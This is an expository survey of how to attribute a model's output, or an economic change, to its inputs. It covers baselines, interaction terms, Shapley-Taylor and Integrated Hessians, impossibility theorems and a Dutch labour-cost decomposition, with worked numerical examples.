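Neutral baselines violate linearity, a drawback Hentschel doesn't mention. The baselines depend on the model's predictions, so a sum of two functions can have different baselines from either function alone. In one of Hentschel's examples, the model is (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Applied to the whole model, the method gives x₁ an average share of 0.44 and x₂ an average share of −0.44. If we apply it to (x₁ − 1)² and x₂ separately, each part has its own neutral value and both average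 shares are zero. The function is additively separable, so the choice of path doesn't affect these shares.

Hentschel treats the neutral-baseline shares as the target and calls expected gradients biased because it misses them even with unlimited data. This is a bias only if those shares are the right target. In this example, expected gradients gives both inputs an average share of zero, which matches what each part of the model does on its own.

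Researchers also disagree about which prediction is neutral. *FRInGe* uses equal probabilities for all classes because this favors none of them. Suppose 90% of the moles that a clinic examines are harmless. Hentschel's reference for a harmless mole is a 90% probability that it is harmless, while the reference in *FRInGe* is 50%. If the model predicts 80%, the shares must add up to a negative number under Hentschel's reference and a positive number under the one in *FRInGe*, because 80% is below the first and above the second.

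*FRInGe* also moves the input gradually until the prediction is close to the reference, instead of looking for real examples. The input may stop short of the reference, so completeness holds only relative to the point it reaches. The paper acknowledges that other references, such as a tie between two classes, may suit other purposes.

### Sampling along the path

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) pick random points on the straight line between an ordinary baseline and the input, use each point as a baseline, and average the resulting shares. The gradient a fraction t of the way from the ordinary baseline to the input counts only if the random baseline comes before it. If all points are equally likely, this happens with probability t, so the procedure amounts to weighting each gradient by t.

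For xy, starting from (0, 0) and ending at (2, 3), this gives

attribution to x = 2 × ∫₀¹ t × 3t dt = 2

attribution to y = 3 × ∫₀¹ t × 2t dt = 2.

The shares add up to 4 instead of 6 because the average output along the line is 2. Kamalov and colleagues prove that the method still satisfies linearity, Dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance, but that its shares add up to the output minus this average, rather than minus the output at the initial baseline.

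They also prove that if the gradients contain random noise, weighting them by t reduces the variance of the shares to a third. But the weighting also shrinks the shares. For a linear function it halves them, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the shares. The weighting helps more when the output changes mainly near the input. In the Inception V4 example, however, the class score rises early on the line, where the weights are smallest.

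The shares still depend on the initial baseline. Starting from (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) gives x a share of about 1.17 and y a share of about 1.67, so y now gets more than x.

### From a point to a population

Each of these proposals still requires the researcher to make choices. Expected gradients requires a population, Hentschel's method requires a population and a definition of neutral, and path sampling requires an initial baseline and a rule for picking points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the reference they used.

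Choosing a population is often still progress, because people can discuss the choice without knowing how the model works. Hentschel grants that the neutral question is only one among many. Someone who wants to know why a lender rejected an application, for instance, should compare it with accepted applications.

Suppose the lender's score is income times years in the current job, in suitable units, and a rejected applicant has an income of 1 and 2 years in the job. The applicant scores 1 point less than a typical applicant with an income of 1 and 3 years in the job, and the straight-line rule attributes the whole difference to time in the job. The applicant scores 7 points less than a typical accepted applicant with an income of 3 and 3 years in the job, and the rule attributes 5 of those points to income and 2 to time in the job. The lender could truthfully name either factor as the main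 one, depending on the comparison, but an applicant who asks what separates them from people who got the loan needs the second.

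## Reporting the interaction as a separate term

All the complete rules described so far assign the whole change to individual inputs, so each of them has to put the interaction term somewhere. An analyst can instead leave that term undivided and report it as a separate item. In a 2012 discussion paper, the economist Martin Biewen recommended this for decompositions in general. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for the starting and final values, his formula for two factors is

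effect of x = f(x₁, y₀) − f(x₀, y₀)

effect of y = f(x₀, y₁) − f(x₀, y₀)

joint effect = f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₁, y₀) − f(x₀, y₁) + f(x₀, y₀).

In the running example, these are 1, 2 and 2.

*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* reports Biewen's two objections to one-at-a-time rules. These rules require an assumption about which factor changed first, which the analyst often doesn't know. They also add the joint effect to one factor's own effect, although neither factor produced it alone. Biewen's formula gives the same result whatever the order of the changes, so the paper calls it path-independent.

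The paper uses the formula to study couples with the same level of education in census data from five countries between 1977 and 2011. The share of such couples depends on how many men and women have each level of education, and on people's preferences about a partner's education. In the United States and Portugal, how the joint effect was treated made little difference. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences was negative on its own but positive when the joint effect was added.

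The positive figure is the effect of the new preferences given the education levels of 1992, while the negative figure is their effect given the education levels of 1977. With Biewen's formula, the analyst doesn't have to choose an order but still has to choose the date from which to measure.

The results also depend on the length of the periods. The paper's results for all three decades are sums of results for shorter periods. If the running example also had data from halfway, at (1.5, 2), the effects of x, y and the joint term would be 0.5, 1 and 0.5 in the first half and 1, 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. The totals would be 1.5 for x, 2.5 for y and only 1 for the joint effect. With n equal steps, the joint effect is 2/n. As n grows, the effects of x and y approach their straight-line shares, 2 and 3, so with frequent enough data the formula turns into a path method.

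Sun and Sundararajan object that the leftover term gives no insight when an investment fund is compared with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 40% of its money in shares that return 5%, while the fund has 60% in shares that return 10%. Shares then add 2 percentage points to the benchmark's return and 6 to the fund's. The larger allocation to shares accounts for 1 point of the 4-point difference, the choice of better shares for 2, and the leftover term for 1.

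The objection is fair if the purpose is to pay bonuses to two managers, because the leftover can't be credited to either of them alone. But the term is informative as a description. It is positive because the fund put extra money into an asset class where its own selections beat the benchmark.

### The inclusion-exclusion expansion

Biewen's formula extends to any number of inputs. *A new method for identifying what Cupid's invisible hand is doing* (2021), for example, applies it to three factors. Let f(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The term for S is

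m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For three inputs, this means taking the output with all three changed, subtracting the three outputs with two changed, adding back the three with one changed, and subtracting the baseline output. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends.

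Each non-empty set of inputs has its own term, so n inputs have 2ⁿ − 1 terms. That is 7 for three inputs, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty.

In Sun and Sundararajan's purchasing example, spending increases by 86. The amount alone accounts for 1 of this, the unit price alone for 44 and the exchange rate alone for 2. The interaction between amount and price accounts for 11, between amount and rate for 0.5, between price and rate for 22, and among all three for 5.5.

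The averaged-order rule divides each of these terms equally among its inputs. The term for all three inputs appears only when the last of them changes, so a one-at-a-time rule gives all of it to that input. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so on average it receives a third of the term. The amount's share is therefore 1 + 11/2 + 0.5/2 + 5.5/3 ≈ 8.6, as before.

Suppose we fix the baseline and require that, for every set of inputs, the terms for the set and its subsets add up to the change in output that the set produces. Then the expansion is unique. A single input's term is the change it produces alone. A pair's term is what remains of the pair's change after we subtract the two single terms, and so on up to the full set.

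Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive the expansion from axioms. They require completeness, no interaction for any group that contains an unused input, and a weak form of linearity. Their remaining axiom sets a group's term to zero if the output is constant whenever all inputs outside the group are at their baseline values. This axiom does much to determine the expansion, because it makes each group's term depend only on how the group affects the output while all other inputs are at the baseline. They justify it by treating the baseline value as the absence of an input, but concede that some models may have no such value and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable.

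The terms use only the function's values at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input, so they don't depend on a path or on the scales of the inputs. They also don't reflect the function's values inside the box. For (x − x²)y between (0, 0) and (1, 1), every term is zero, although the straight-line shares are nonzero.

### How the baseline changes the interaction

For the function xy with baseline (r, s) and input (2, 3), the expansion gives (2 − r)s for x, r(3 − s) for y and (2 − r)(3 − s) for the interaction between them.

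| Comparison | x alone | y alone | Joint effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From (1, 1) to (2, 3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The same change, measured from the end point | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| From (0, 0) to (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| From (0, 3) to (2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, the baseline is (2, 3). The separate effects, 3 and 4, each include the extra 2 that x and y produce together. The joint effect of −2 corrects for this double counting and doesn't mean that x and y work against each other. Averaging the first two rows gives Bennet's split, which has no interaction term.

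When an analysis compares two dates, readers can easily follow the convention of starting from the earlier one. When it compares men's and women's pay, neither group comes first, so the sign of the joint effect depends on which sex the analyst takes as the baseline.

The third row is the most troubling for models. A zero baseline turns every product into pure interaction, so the expansion assigns nothing to x or y separately. If the baseline instead sets x to its final value, the same product has no interaction. A claim that a model "uses an interaction" between two inputs in a particular case is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

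### Pairwise terms for models

A separate interaction term can distinguish cases that have the same individual attributions. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) consider a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both inputs are on as when both are off. For an exact version of this function, with outputs of 0 and 1, the expansion gives 1 for each input and −2 for their interaction when both are on, and zero for all three terms when both are off.

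Since the full expansion has too many terms, most methods report only single inputs and pairs, or groups up to a chosen size. They then have to assign the terms for larger groups to smaller groups, which is another division problem.

The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, splits the terms for larger groups equally among the largest groups it reports. If those are pairs, single inputs keep their own terms, and each pair gets its own term plus an equal share of the term for every larger group that contains it. In the purchasing example, each pair gets a third of the three-way term of 5.5, so the term for price and exchange rate rises from 22 to about 23.8.

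Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this is the only index that satisfies versions of linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness, together with an axiom that bars crediting a larger interaction to any group below the maximum size. An older alternative, the Shapley interaction index, isn't complete. For a product of three binary inputs, all equal to 1, it gives each pair 1/2, so the pairs add up to 1.5 although the output is 1.

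"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index" also criticises the older index for giving an unintuitive −2 to the group of all three inputs in a majority vote. But this is the inclusion-exclusion term. Each pair is enough for a majority and gets 1, so the term for all three must reduce the total from 3 to 1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the same −2 if it reports groups of three.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) describes uniqueness theorems for the Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor interaction indices, each based on a different set of axioms. As with single inputs, anyone using these theorems to pick an index must first choose which axioms to require.

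Computing the Shapley-Taylor index exactly takes exponential time. Dhamdhere and colleagues, studying a model that rates film reviews, first used integrated gradients to select influential words and then looked for interactions only among those. In one review, the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change. This shortcut reintroduces the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses, and it can overlook a word whose own effect and interactions cancel out.

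#### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues' own method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The straight-line share of x is itself a function of the inputs, so the same rule can divide it between x and y. For a baseline b and an input a, the joint effect of inputs i and j is

2(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(b + st(a − b)) ds dt.

In the running example, Integrated Hessians splits x's share of 2 into 1.5 for x and 0.5 for y, and y's share of 3 into 2.5 for y and 0.5 for x. The two 0.5 parts add up to a joint effect of 1, while the inclusion-exclusion expansion gives 2. Integrated Hessians counts the other half of the interaction in the separate effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this a flaw. They propose taking the terms for single inputs and pairs from the expansion, and using Integrated Hessians only to divide the terms for three or more inputs.

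Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call the same problem leakage. In a small network that adds integers, a minus sign should have no effect until a number follows it, but Integrated Hessians assigns it an effect on its own. Their alternative keeps input i at its actual value and measures how its attribution changes when input j moves from the baseline to its actual value. This separates the individual effects cleanly, but how the joint part is divided depends on the underlying attribution method. For x + xy² with a zero baseline, the joint part is xy², which integrated gradients divides in proportion to the exponents and the Shapley value divides equally.

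Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and Integrated Hessians would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace the units with a smooth approximation, so they explain a slightly different network. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the whole function with random noise, and the analyst has to choose how much.

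The number of pairs is another obstacle. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases with 500 inputs each, and their own method was much faster. But *SmoothHess* puts the number of pairs for a typical ImageNet photograph at about 10 billion, and describes the amount of computation as a problem for all interaction methods.

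#### What replaces an absent input

An interaction term also depends on what an absent input means. Sarpong and Commey list three options: a fixed reference value, values from a reference population, or values that are likely given the inputs still present. The last option can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model outputs x and ignores a second input y, which always equals x in the data. Both inputs average 0, and both are 1 in the case being explained. The expected output is then 1 if we know x, y or both, so the terms are 1 for x, 1 for y and −1 for the pair. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) also finds that, with this treatment of absent inputs, the Shapley-Taylor index no longer guarantees zero credit for an input the model ignores.

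### Interactions in language models

A prompt can contain hundreds of words, so researchers can't examine every group of words. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the fact that only a few groups usually matter. They run the model on many copies of a text, each with different words masked, and choose the masks with an error-correcting code to find the important groups without listing every possible group. The method handles about 1,000 inputs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but SPEX identifies the double negative.

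SPEX doesn't estimate inclusion-exclusion terms, because errors in the measured outputs build up when many of them are added and subtracted. It uses Fourier terms, which measure effects from the average over all possible masks. In the running example, where x is 1 or 2 and y is 1 or 3, the output is

3 ± 1 ± 1.5 ± 0.5.

The sign before 1 is plus if x has its final value, the sign before 1.5 is plus if y has its final value, and the sign before 0.5 is the product of the other two. On average, therefore, changing x adds 2 and changing y adds 3. The joint term is +0.5 at both the start and the end, so it contributes nothing to the change.

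With more inputs, these average effects are called Banzhaf values, and they may not add up to the total. In the purchasing example, they add up to about 84.6 instead of 86. Also, because all masks are weighted equally, nearly all the evidence for a long text comes from versions with about half the words missing.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs and groups of up to five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group matters, the groups that leave out one of its members usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers train them to predict the model's output on masked texts and then extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. The researchers call an explanation faithful if it predicts the outputs for random masks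 well, which is narrower than faithfulness to the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also use trees in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, but add an optional correction for the trees' errors. Their method was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes less reliable as groups get larger, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. The method can compute up to ten indices, all weighted sums of the same inclusion-exclusion terms, so a user still has to choose the weights.

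Even a precisely estimated interaction term may hold for only one wording of a prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". They counted a term as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the large terms were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. In one question, the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, while the term for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed.

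Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models' reasoning. Part of it may be arithmetic, since a term for four words combines 16 outputs, and small shifts in them can add up without changing the answer. This would fit their finding that terms for larger groups tend to be less stable. They also allow a second kind of term, which counts if any word in a group is present. This doubles the number of terms to 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the 2ⁿ outputs no longer determine the terms, and the expansion is no longer unique even with a fixed baseline.

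## What a faithful split would have to do

People who explain a model usually want the explanation to be faithful, which means true to what the model computes. Applied to a set of attributions, the word has at least four senses:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Removal accuracy:** each attribution equals that input's removal effect, which is how much output disappears when we set the input back to its baseline value and keep the others.
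- **Independence of recording:** the attributions stay the same when someone records the inputs on different scales.
- **Predictiveness:** someone who sees the attributions can work out what the model does when an input changes.

Independence of recording is compatible with completeness and with removal accuracy. The averaged-order shares and the removal effects both use only the outputs at the corners of the box, so stretching a scale doesn't change either of them. But completeness and removal accuracy conflict.

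### Completeness against removal accuracy

For two inputs, with the subscript 0 for baseline values and 1 for actual values,

removal effect of x = f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₀, y₁)

removal effect of y = f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₁, y₀).

The total change from the baseline (x₀, y₀) to the input (x₁, y₁) is f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₀, y₀). Add the two removal effects and subtract this total. What remains is f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₁, y₀) − f(x₀, y₁) + f(x₀, y₀), the interaction term. Therefore

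sum of the removal effects = total change + interaction term,

and one number per input can satisfy both requirements only when the interaction term is zero.

For the function xy at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, setting either input to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each removal effect is 6. The two effects sum to 12, which is the total change of 6 plus an interaction term of 6. The straight-line path gives each input a share of 3, half its removal effect. The shares in any complete split must sum to the total change of 6, so they always total 6 less than the removal effects.

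An equal split can also overstate the effect of removing an input. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if an email contains either of two suspicious words and 0 otherwise. If both words are present, deleting one changes nothing, so both removal effects are zero even though the two words caused the flag. The interaction term is −1. An equal split gives each word 1/2, which correctly shows that the words together account for the flag but wrongly suggests that deleting one of them would lower the output.

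With three inputs, the removal effects can add up to the total change by coincidence. The function 2xy − xyz at (1, 1, 1), measured from zero, has removal effects of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, the total change. But removing x and y together lowers the output by 1, not by 2.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues therefore look at groups of inputs in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their property Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any n inputs to add up to the effect of removing those inputs together. With n = 1 this is removal accuracy, and with n equal to the number of inputs it is completeness. If the property holds for every n, the output at each corner of the box is the final output minus the attributions of the removed inputs, so every interaction term is zero. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per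 input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

They prove that the five methods they compare all have the property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The condition is strict because one of the five multiplies each input by the gradient at that point. For integrated gradients alone, an additively separable function is enough. For example, with x² + y and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns x² to x, which is exactly how much the output falls when x is set to zero.

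In one test, Ancona and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and blanked out pixels one at a time, starting with those with the highest attributions. Blanking the pixels with the largest removal effects lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, blanking the ones picked by integrated gradients lowered it more. They suggest that many pixels in the middle of the image mattered little alone but a lot together. All the methods agreed on a shallow network that rated film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

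### Whether completeness is worth having

Whenever inputs interact, an analyst who wants one number per input has to give up one of the two requirements, and people disagree about which one.

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, argues that completeness is valuable because it guarantees that the attributions account for the entire prediction. In the post's example, a classifier recognises a fireboat in a photograph with a score of 0.999961, but multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gives 0.000046. A completeness check immediately shows that something is wrong with the gradients. But the check can raise a false alarm, because removal effects fail it on every product of inputs and still describe the model correctly.

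In the comments on the post by Apollo Research, one reader doubts that anyone needs completeness and thinks no sensible method can achieve it. The reader also doubts attribution in general, including in decision-making, and sees no reason to care about a model's derivative at the baseline. Another commenter defends completeness as a form of normalisation, arguing that numbers without any bound hardly count as attributions, and asks whether the reader would also reject Shapley values in ordinary coalition games. Both say they aren't confident.

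The normalisation argument is strong when there is a fixed amount to divide. For example, a firm that spent 5 euros more can't charge its departments 7. The argument is much weaker when the aim is to understand a model, because a removal effect is already in units of the output and anyone can check it by running the model once more.

Apollo Research also abandons completeness at a later step. To measure how strongly features in adjacent layers interact across a dataset, it takes the root mean square of the attributions for individual examples, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. The results no longer add up to any particular quantity, but Apollo Research finds the measure workable. In this application, it uses completeness only to help choose a formula.

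Another argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation. If two layers have d features each, measuring the effect of every feature in one layer on every feature in the next by removal takes about d² runs of the network, according to the same discussion. Integrated gradients takes about d runs for each step on the line, plus backward passes to compute gradients. With 1,000 features and 20 steps, that is about 20,000 runs instead of a million.

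Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to completeness for a different reason. Combined with Dummy and linearity, completeness makes the attributions for a smooth function equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If similar functions must also get similar attributions, the function's curvature limits the remainder. They conclude that the axioms are "overly restrictive" and that methods satisfying them may share the known faults of gradients. This is convincing for nearly linear models, but for strongly curved ones the remainder can be as large as the attributions themselves, so the methods can still differ widely.

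One approach keeps only linearity and builds attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. A version of it gives each input the model's average output over all values of the other inputs. For xy with inputs between 0 and 1, both inputs get 1/4 at (1/2, 1/2), where the output is also 1/4, so the scores add up to twice the output and violate completeness. That may be acceptable, but this version also violates Dummy, because it gives y a score of 1/2 when the model outputs x and ignores y. Subtracting the model's average output from every score would fix the second problem.

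### What a user can predict

Whether attributions let someone predict a model's behaviour depends on the question and on what the person already knows about the model. Ancona and colleagues give an example with two investments, of $100,000 and $1,000, which grow by factors of 1.05 and 10 in a linear model. The first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, but an extra dollar would earn far more in the second. The inputs don't interact, and all the usual methods agree on the attributions, but someone deciding where to invest still has to divide each attribution by the amount invested.

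On a product, removal effects pass this kind of test and complete splits don't. Suppose we know a model is multilinear and want to predict how its output at (2, 3) changes if x rises to 2.5. The removal effect of x is 6 over a distance of 2, or 3 per unit, so we predict a rise of 1.5, which is correct for xy. The straight-line share of 3 gives 1.5 per unit and a predicted rise of 0.75, half the true figure. The share is too small because it averages the effect of x over the line, where y averages 1.5 instead of 3.

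If we don't know the form of the model, completeness can leave us with no information about such changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP is a widely used version of the averaged-order rule that replaces absent inputs with values from a population. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

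An input can have the same attribution in two models even if raising it slightly would have opposite effects on their outputs. Models A and B, for example, each depend on a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. A outputs x/2, while B outputs 2x until x reaches 1 and 3 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so x gets an attribution of 1 in each. Raising x slightly above 2 increases A's output and decreases B's.

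Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether raising x would increase the output. Any rule they follow must treat models A and B alike. If they answer "yes" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

Neither model has an interaction term, and the attribution equals the removal effect in both. Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are also sums of single-input functions. This failure is therefore separate from the conflict between completeness and removal accuracy, and a better way of dividing products wouldn't fix it.

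The theorem applies to several tasks for which people use attributions. One is recourse, or finding out what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision. Another is detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark in a medical image. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone defines the task concretely, running the model repeatedly can outperform many elaborate attribution methods.

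Their result shows that a method can do no better than guessing on some models in a class, but it gives little indication of how often this happens with trained ones. It also doesn't cover methods that violate completeness or linearity, such as the plain gradient. At x = 2, the gradient is 1/2 for model A and −1 for model B, which correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change. The problem also may not arise when the question is about returning an input to its baseline. In a separable model, the input's attribution is exactly what the output loses when that input goes back.

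The theorem limits what a user can infer from the numbers an attribution method produces. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is misleading because integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### Restricting the class of models

Attributions are more useful if we know that the model is simple. In the example, suppose the slope of the output changes by at most β for each unit of x. An attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means an average slope of 1/2, and the slope at x = 2 can differ from this average by at most β. If β is below 1/2, raising x slightly from 2 must increase the output. This rules out Model B, whose slope jumps from 2 to −1.

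In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this reply for tabular data. A user starts with a class of functions that could be the model and discards those that disagree with the model's prediction for one case. The explanation may then rule out more functions. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions can no longer produce every pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before the explanation.

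By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other cases in tiny regions and assign them any outputs without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it can't do this for a large set.

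The negative result holds even for sums of deep trees that each use one input. For these models, SHAP recovers each tree's contribution exactly, apart from subtracting its average. A user can thus have an entirely correct attribution for one case and still learn nothing certain from it about others. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Günther and colleagues also prove that this remains true for any finite number of explanations.

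Integrated gradients uses the gradient at many points instead of one, but a similar argument applies. If there are at least two inputs, randomly drawn cases almost never fall on the line from the baseline to the case being explained. We can therefore change a differentiable function inside a thin tube around that line, without affecting its output for the randomly drawn cases, and give any input that varies along the line whatever attribution we like.

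This standard is very strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. In a class this flexible, knowing a million predictions wouldn't determine the next one either. A model that behaves strangely only at the points someone happened to explain is possible but contrived, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future work. They advise that an explanation should come with information about how complex or stable the model is, which still seems right. The attributions alone don't contain a figure like β, so it has to come from elsewhere.

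### Narrowing the question

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task first, which avoids the problem for any model one can run. For example, running the model at x = 2.1 shows whether a slightly higher x increases the output, without needing a baseline, path or axioms. Model A gives 1.05 and model B gives 0.9.

The lender's model from earlier, which multiplies income by years in the current job, illustrates such answers. An applicant with an income of 1 and 2 years in the job scores 2. One more year would raise the score to 3, and one more unit of income would raise it to 4. Both statements are exact. Making both changes would raise the score to 6, a gain of 4, while the separate gains of 1 and 2 add up to only 3, but the applicant has no reason to want the two totals to match.

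But each run answers only one question, so this approach suits people who know what they want to ask. That question is also about the model. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effects in the world, which depend on how the data came about. For example, an applicant who changes employer to earn more goes back to zero years in the job, but rerunning the model with only a higher income leaves the years unchanged.

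The answers to some narrow questions describe a whole region of inputs. If we know the closest input that would receive a different decision, we also know that every closer input receives the same decision as the original. Günther and colleagues show that such an explanation is informative even for arbitrarily deep trees and for all continuous functions. The software people use searches for a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so we cannot draw the same conclusion about the region from its results.

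### Giving up one number per input

The conflict between completeness and removal accuracy disappears if we score groups of inputs. For xy at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, a single score of 6 for x and y together equals both the total change and the effect of removing the pair. The terms of the full inclusion-exclusion expansion give the exact output after any group of inputs is removed.

It doesn't help with models A and B. Both have a single term of 1 for x, although setting x to 1 gives an output of 1/2 in one and 2 in the other. To tell them apart, an explanation has to show how the output varies with x, for example as a curve. For an additively separable model, one curve per input describes the whole model. With interactions, the curve for one input changes with the values of the others.

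*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, then recommends group scores and trains networks that learn which inputs to group. It describes its assumptions as the "polar opposite" of those in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because ordinary attributions already fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. The contrast seems overstated, since model B is also simple, with only two straight pieces. But the two results need different remedies, because grouping deals with inputs that act together, while Bilodeau and colleagues' problem remains even with a single input.

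Correlated inputs also cause trouble when several models fit the same data equally well. Suppose income and spending are almost interchangeable in the data, and one lender's model relies mainly on income while an equally accurate one relies mainly on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) all at once. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves income and spending tied. The proof takes four lines and is formalised in the proof assistant Lean. It is still possible to rank the inputs of a single model, but a lender that retrains its model every month may have to give applicants a different main reason each time, or else tell them that the data can't separate income from spending.

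## Recalculations on economic data

The theorems show that rules for dividing a change can disagree, but not by how much they disagree on real data. Economists have measured this by applying many rules to the same recorded change.

### Dutch labour costs

A widely cited example is the study of 214 Dutch sectors by Dietzenbacher and Los, which later appeared in Spanish as *Técnicas de descomposición estructural* (2005). It covers the years from 1986 to 1992. Their data came from input-output tables, which record how much each sector buys from every other. A sector's labour costs are then the product of four factors, some of which are whole tables of numbers:

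- the sector's labour cost per guilder of output
- technology, meaning how much each sector needs from the others to produce its output
- the mix of final demand, meaning how households, the government, investors and foreign buyers divide their spending among products
- the level of final demand, meaning how much each of these groups spends in total.

The technology factor also includes some price changes, because the tables use current prices. Dietzenbacher and Los see no theoretical reason to prefer any of the 24 possible orders.

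Labour costs grew fastest among economic consultants, from 539 to 1,436 million guilders. The table shows how the 24 orders divide this rise of 897 million. The last column gives the log-mean shares that de Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, later calculated from the same tables.

| Factor | Smallest share | Largest share | Mean of 24 orders | Log-mean rule |
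|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | 8.2 | 21.4 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Technology | 392.5 | 517.3 | 454.2 | 458.9 |
| Mix of final demand | 176.7 | 238.8 | 207.2 | 208.1 |
| Level of final demand | 142.9 | 301.1 | 221.2 | 216.3 |

The level of final demand accounts for 16% to 34% of the rise, depending on the order in which the inputs are changed. Demand grows by about 26.5% in either case, but this growth adds 143 million if the level changes first and applies to the original 539 million, and 301 million if it changes last and applies to about 1,135 million.

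In bars and restaurants, where labour costs rose from 189 to 416 million, the order can reverse a conclusion. In one order, the mix of final demand accounts for 53% of the rise and its level for 26%, so a shift in spending towards eating out appears to have mattered twice as much as general growth in spending. In another order, the mix accounts for 37% and the level for 44%, so general growth appears to have mattered more. The two factors together account for about 80% in both orders, so the orders differ mainly in how they assign the interaction between them.

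These sectors had unusually large increases, but the problem is widespread. Averaged over all sectors, the gap between a factor's largest and smallest shares, as a percentage of its mean share, was 31% for the level of demand, 43% for labour cost per unit, 55% for technology and 60% for the mix. Merging sectors reduced the gaps, but even when Dietzenbacher and Los treated the whole economy as a single sector, the gap was still 13% for the level of demand and 24% for labour cost per unit.

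Some conclusions hold in every order. The level of final demand was always the largest factor in the rise in total labour costs, accounting for 60% to 69% of the increase of 79,233 million guilders across all sectors.

### Why the averages agree

Dietzenbacher and Los found that averaging the results from one order and its reverse nearly reproduced the mean of all 24 orders. For labour costs, the two means differed by less than half a percent on average, although the difference could be larger in individual sectors. However, the two orders gave a poor estimate of the full range. For technology, they spanned less than half of it in 54% of the sectors.

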